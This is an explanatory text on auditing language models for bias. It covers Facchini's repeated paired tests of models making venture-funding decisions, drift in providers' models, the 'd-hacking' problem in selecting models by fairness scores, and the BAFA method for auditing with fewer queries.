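An audit in New York remains valid for a year, but when a company buys access to a language model, the provider can change or withdraw that model at any time. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, studied the consequences by running the same paired test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, with 248,400 requests in total.

Each model acted as a venture capital fund. It read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university changed. The 36 names signalled two genders and six origins. The six universities included three elite ones, Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, along with Utah, Sussex and the Harbin Institute of Technology. One run of a model covered 216 founder profiles, each submitted 25 times, for 5,400 requests.

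In all 16 runs with the main pitch, founders from elite universities received more money on average. University is not a protected trait, and Facchini does not claim that this preference is unfair. The preference was useful for the study because it was large and all the models shared it, which made changes easier to detect. The models also favoured women in all 16 runs, and sex is a protected trait.

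The table gives each gap in standard deviations (the difference in average investment divided by how much investments vary). The first figure in each pair is for the model tested in September 2025, and the second is for its provider's newer model a year later.

| Model tested in 2025 | What happened to it | Gap for elite universities | Gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Still available; shutdown set for January 2027 | 0.47 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.15 |
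| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down in June 2026 | 0.42 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Withdrawn in May 2026 from the service used for the test | 0.24 → 0.77 | 0.19 → 0.54 |
| Mistral Large (2024 version) | Retired in May 2026 | 0.23 → 0.51 | 0.07 → 0.19 |

Whether a gap grows or shrinks between model versions can depend on how it is measured. Mistral's gap in favor of elite universities fell from about €24,000 to €20,000 but more than doubled in standard deviations, because the newer model's investments varied much less. With DeepSeek's newer model, the elite advantage among funded founders fell from about €30,000 to €9,000, while the gap in the share of founders who got funding rose from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who compared only the amounts that funded founders received would have reported an improvement.

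Facchini distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model behind a name stays the same but the provider changes how it runs, for example by adding a safety filter or altering default settings. In product drift, the provider removes the model or puts a different one behind the name. For example, in October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced the switch in a list of changes on its website, but not in the model's answers.

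The evidence for product drift is strong because the providers documented the retirements and replacements, but the evidence for version drift is weaker. Only GPT-4.1 was available under the same name in both years. Its gap for elite universities shrank from 0.47 to 0.37, and its 0.30 advantage for French names over white American ones disappeared. A combined test of nine effects found a significant change (p = 0.005), but no single effect changed significantly once Facchini allowed for differences between individual names and for multiple testing. Facchini had no record of which model answered in 2025, so OpenAI could have substituted another one. Facchini also finalized the version drift hypothesis only after the first two rounds of data were in.

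Ordinary variation between runs also makes it hard to tell whether a model has changed. GPT-4.1's gap for women rose from 0.18 to 0.22 over the year and returned to 0.18 five weeks later, so the yearly change was no larger than the short-term one. In those same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's gap rose from 0.71 to 0.88 for elite universities and from 0.41 to 0.50 for women, and both increases were statistically significant. But Facchini repeated the test only once per model and cannot say whether Claude changed or varies this much between runs. As with the noise floor for single answers, an auditor needs several runs close together before attributing a difference to a change by the provider.

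### Repeating an audit after a change

Facchini proposes that organisations repeat an audit whenever the model changes, instead of on a fixed date. Providers promise too little advance notice to guarantee that a model will last a year. The promised notice ranges from none to six months for generally available models, and in the two cases Facchini could check, OpenAI and Mistral each gave three months instead of their stated six. None of the standard contracts guarantees that a particular model will stay the same.

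This proposal would work well for announced replacements, because an employer would test the new model before switching to it, as it would a new tool. It would work less well for version drift, because providers rarely give a date for such changes. Facchini therefore also wants every answer to state which model produced it. That would have exposed Google's redirection, but it would not have explained Claude's results, since the model name in its answers stayed the same. Scheduled tests are still necessary to catch unannounced changes.

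The idea is also hard to apply to New York's audits because they normally use records of past decisions, and a new model has none on the day it starts. An employer could run stored applications through the old and new models and compare impact ratios before the switch, then audit the new model's real decisions once there are enough. Readers of a published audit often cannot tell whether it describes the tool in use. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits.

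Facchini also suggests auditing several models from the same provider or type, on the theory that a widely shared bias will persist when any one model is replaced. The results support this for the direction of the bias but not its size. The preference for elite universities was significant in 33 of 36 combinations of six models and six pitches, but its size varied considerably among them. A legal threshold such as 0.8 depends on size, so a test of last year's models could justify suspicion of a new one but could not show that it passes.

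The EU's rules leave a similar gap. Facchini notes that a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model must monitor the system, but that the AI Act does not appear to set a notice period for changes to the underlying model. (Venture funding is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so it would not cover this particular system.)

### Choosing the model with the best fairness score

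A result can also fail to last because of how the developer chose the model. Black and colleagues call this d-hacking (discrimination hacking), by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report the one that looks significant.

Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true gap of 8 percentage points between two groups. The test set is small, so the measured gaps vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 3 points. On average, the lowest of the 20 measured gaps will be about 2.4 points. If the developer picks that model and reports its score, the gap among real applicants will probably be about 8 points. This can happen without any cheating, since the developer may have followed good advice to compare many models and choose the fairest.

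Black and colleagues demonstrated the effect with mortgage data from Boston. They trained four types of model to reduce the gap in approval rates between men and women, using ten random divisions of the data into training and test sets. Logistic regression had the largest average gap, at 20 points, compared with 10.6 for the decision tree and about 10 for the other two. Yet in one of the ten divisions, its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer could have made logistic regression look best by reporting only that division.

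A change in population can have the same result. In a second experiment, the researchers trained and tested models in one Boston county, then applied them to a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 9 to 31 points, and the type of model that had been fairest in the Boston county was no longer fairest in the rural area. A similar shift may explain the gaps that appeared at pymetrics after its models passed their tests.

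The simplest remedy is to choose a model using one set of data and measure its fairness on a separate set. Black and colleagues also recommend reporting the uncertainty in fairness scores, recording every test and committing to a method in advance. A regulator could hold a secret test set but would need to replace it regularly, because developers who submitted enough models could gradually learn to pass it. Courts already ask plaintiffs to show that a disparity is not due to chance, and the researchers argue that companies claiming to be fair should meet a comparable standard.

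### Audits that need fewer queries

Frequent audits are expensive if each one requires thousands of requests. With random sampling, halving the margin of error takes about four times as many requests. An auditor can reduce this number by setting the sample size in advance, based on the smallest gap that matters, or by sampling each group separately so that the number of requests for small groups doesn't depend on chance. Active auditing can reduce it further by using the answers so far to choose the next request.

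*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of this kind, called BAFA, for systems that score text. BAFA measures how often a system scores a randomly chosen positive case, such as an abusive comment, higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The fairness gap is the difference in that rate between two groups.

BAFA first sends the system a small, balanced set of texts. It then trains two small language models as stand-ins, both of which must roughly reproduce every score received so far:

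|stand-in's score − system's score| ≤ λ

where λ is the permitted error. Within that limit, one stand-in makes the fairness gap as large as possible and the other makes it as small as possible. The true gap should lie between the two, and the midpoint is the estimate. BAFA next queries the texts on which the stand-ins disagree most, since those answers are likely to rule out the most possibilities. It repeats these steps until the range is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

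Hartmann and colleagues tested it on two systems, using pools of about 50,000 texts. The table shows how many queries each method needed before its average error fell below a given level:

| System and permitted error | BAFA | Sampling each group separately |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive comments, 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Abusive comments, 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Occupations from biographies, 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
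| Occupations from biographies, 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The 41-fold saving in the first row is the best case, from a system the researchers had deliberately made very biased by reversing some of its training labels. For the biographies, they used GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model they had not altered, and the saving was about fivefold at the stricter level and small at the looser one.

A real auditor would probably need more queries than the table suggests. Hartmann and colleagues could tell when the error fell below 0.02 because they knew the right answer for the whole pool. An auditor sees only the range between the stand-ins. That range may take longer to narrow, and it could miss the true gap if neither stand-in can imitate the system well. BAFA reduces the number of queries, but it also needs the correct label and the person's group for the texts in the pool, so an auditor still has to find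 out who was abusive, qualified or entitled to benefits.

The method does not apply directly to Facchini's paired test or to New York's impact ratios, which measure different things. For a language model that may change without notice, an auditor could run a small fixed set of paired cases every week and run the full audit only when the results shift. The weekly test would need a stricter threshold than a single test, because 52 tests a year at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms even if nothing changed.
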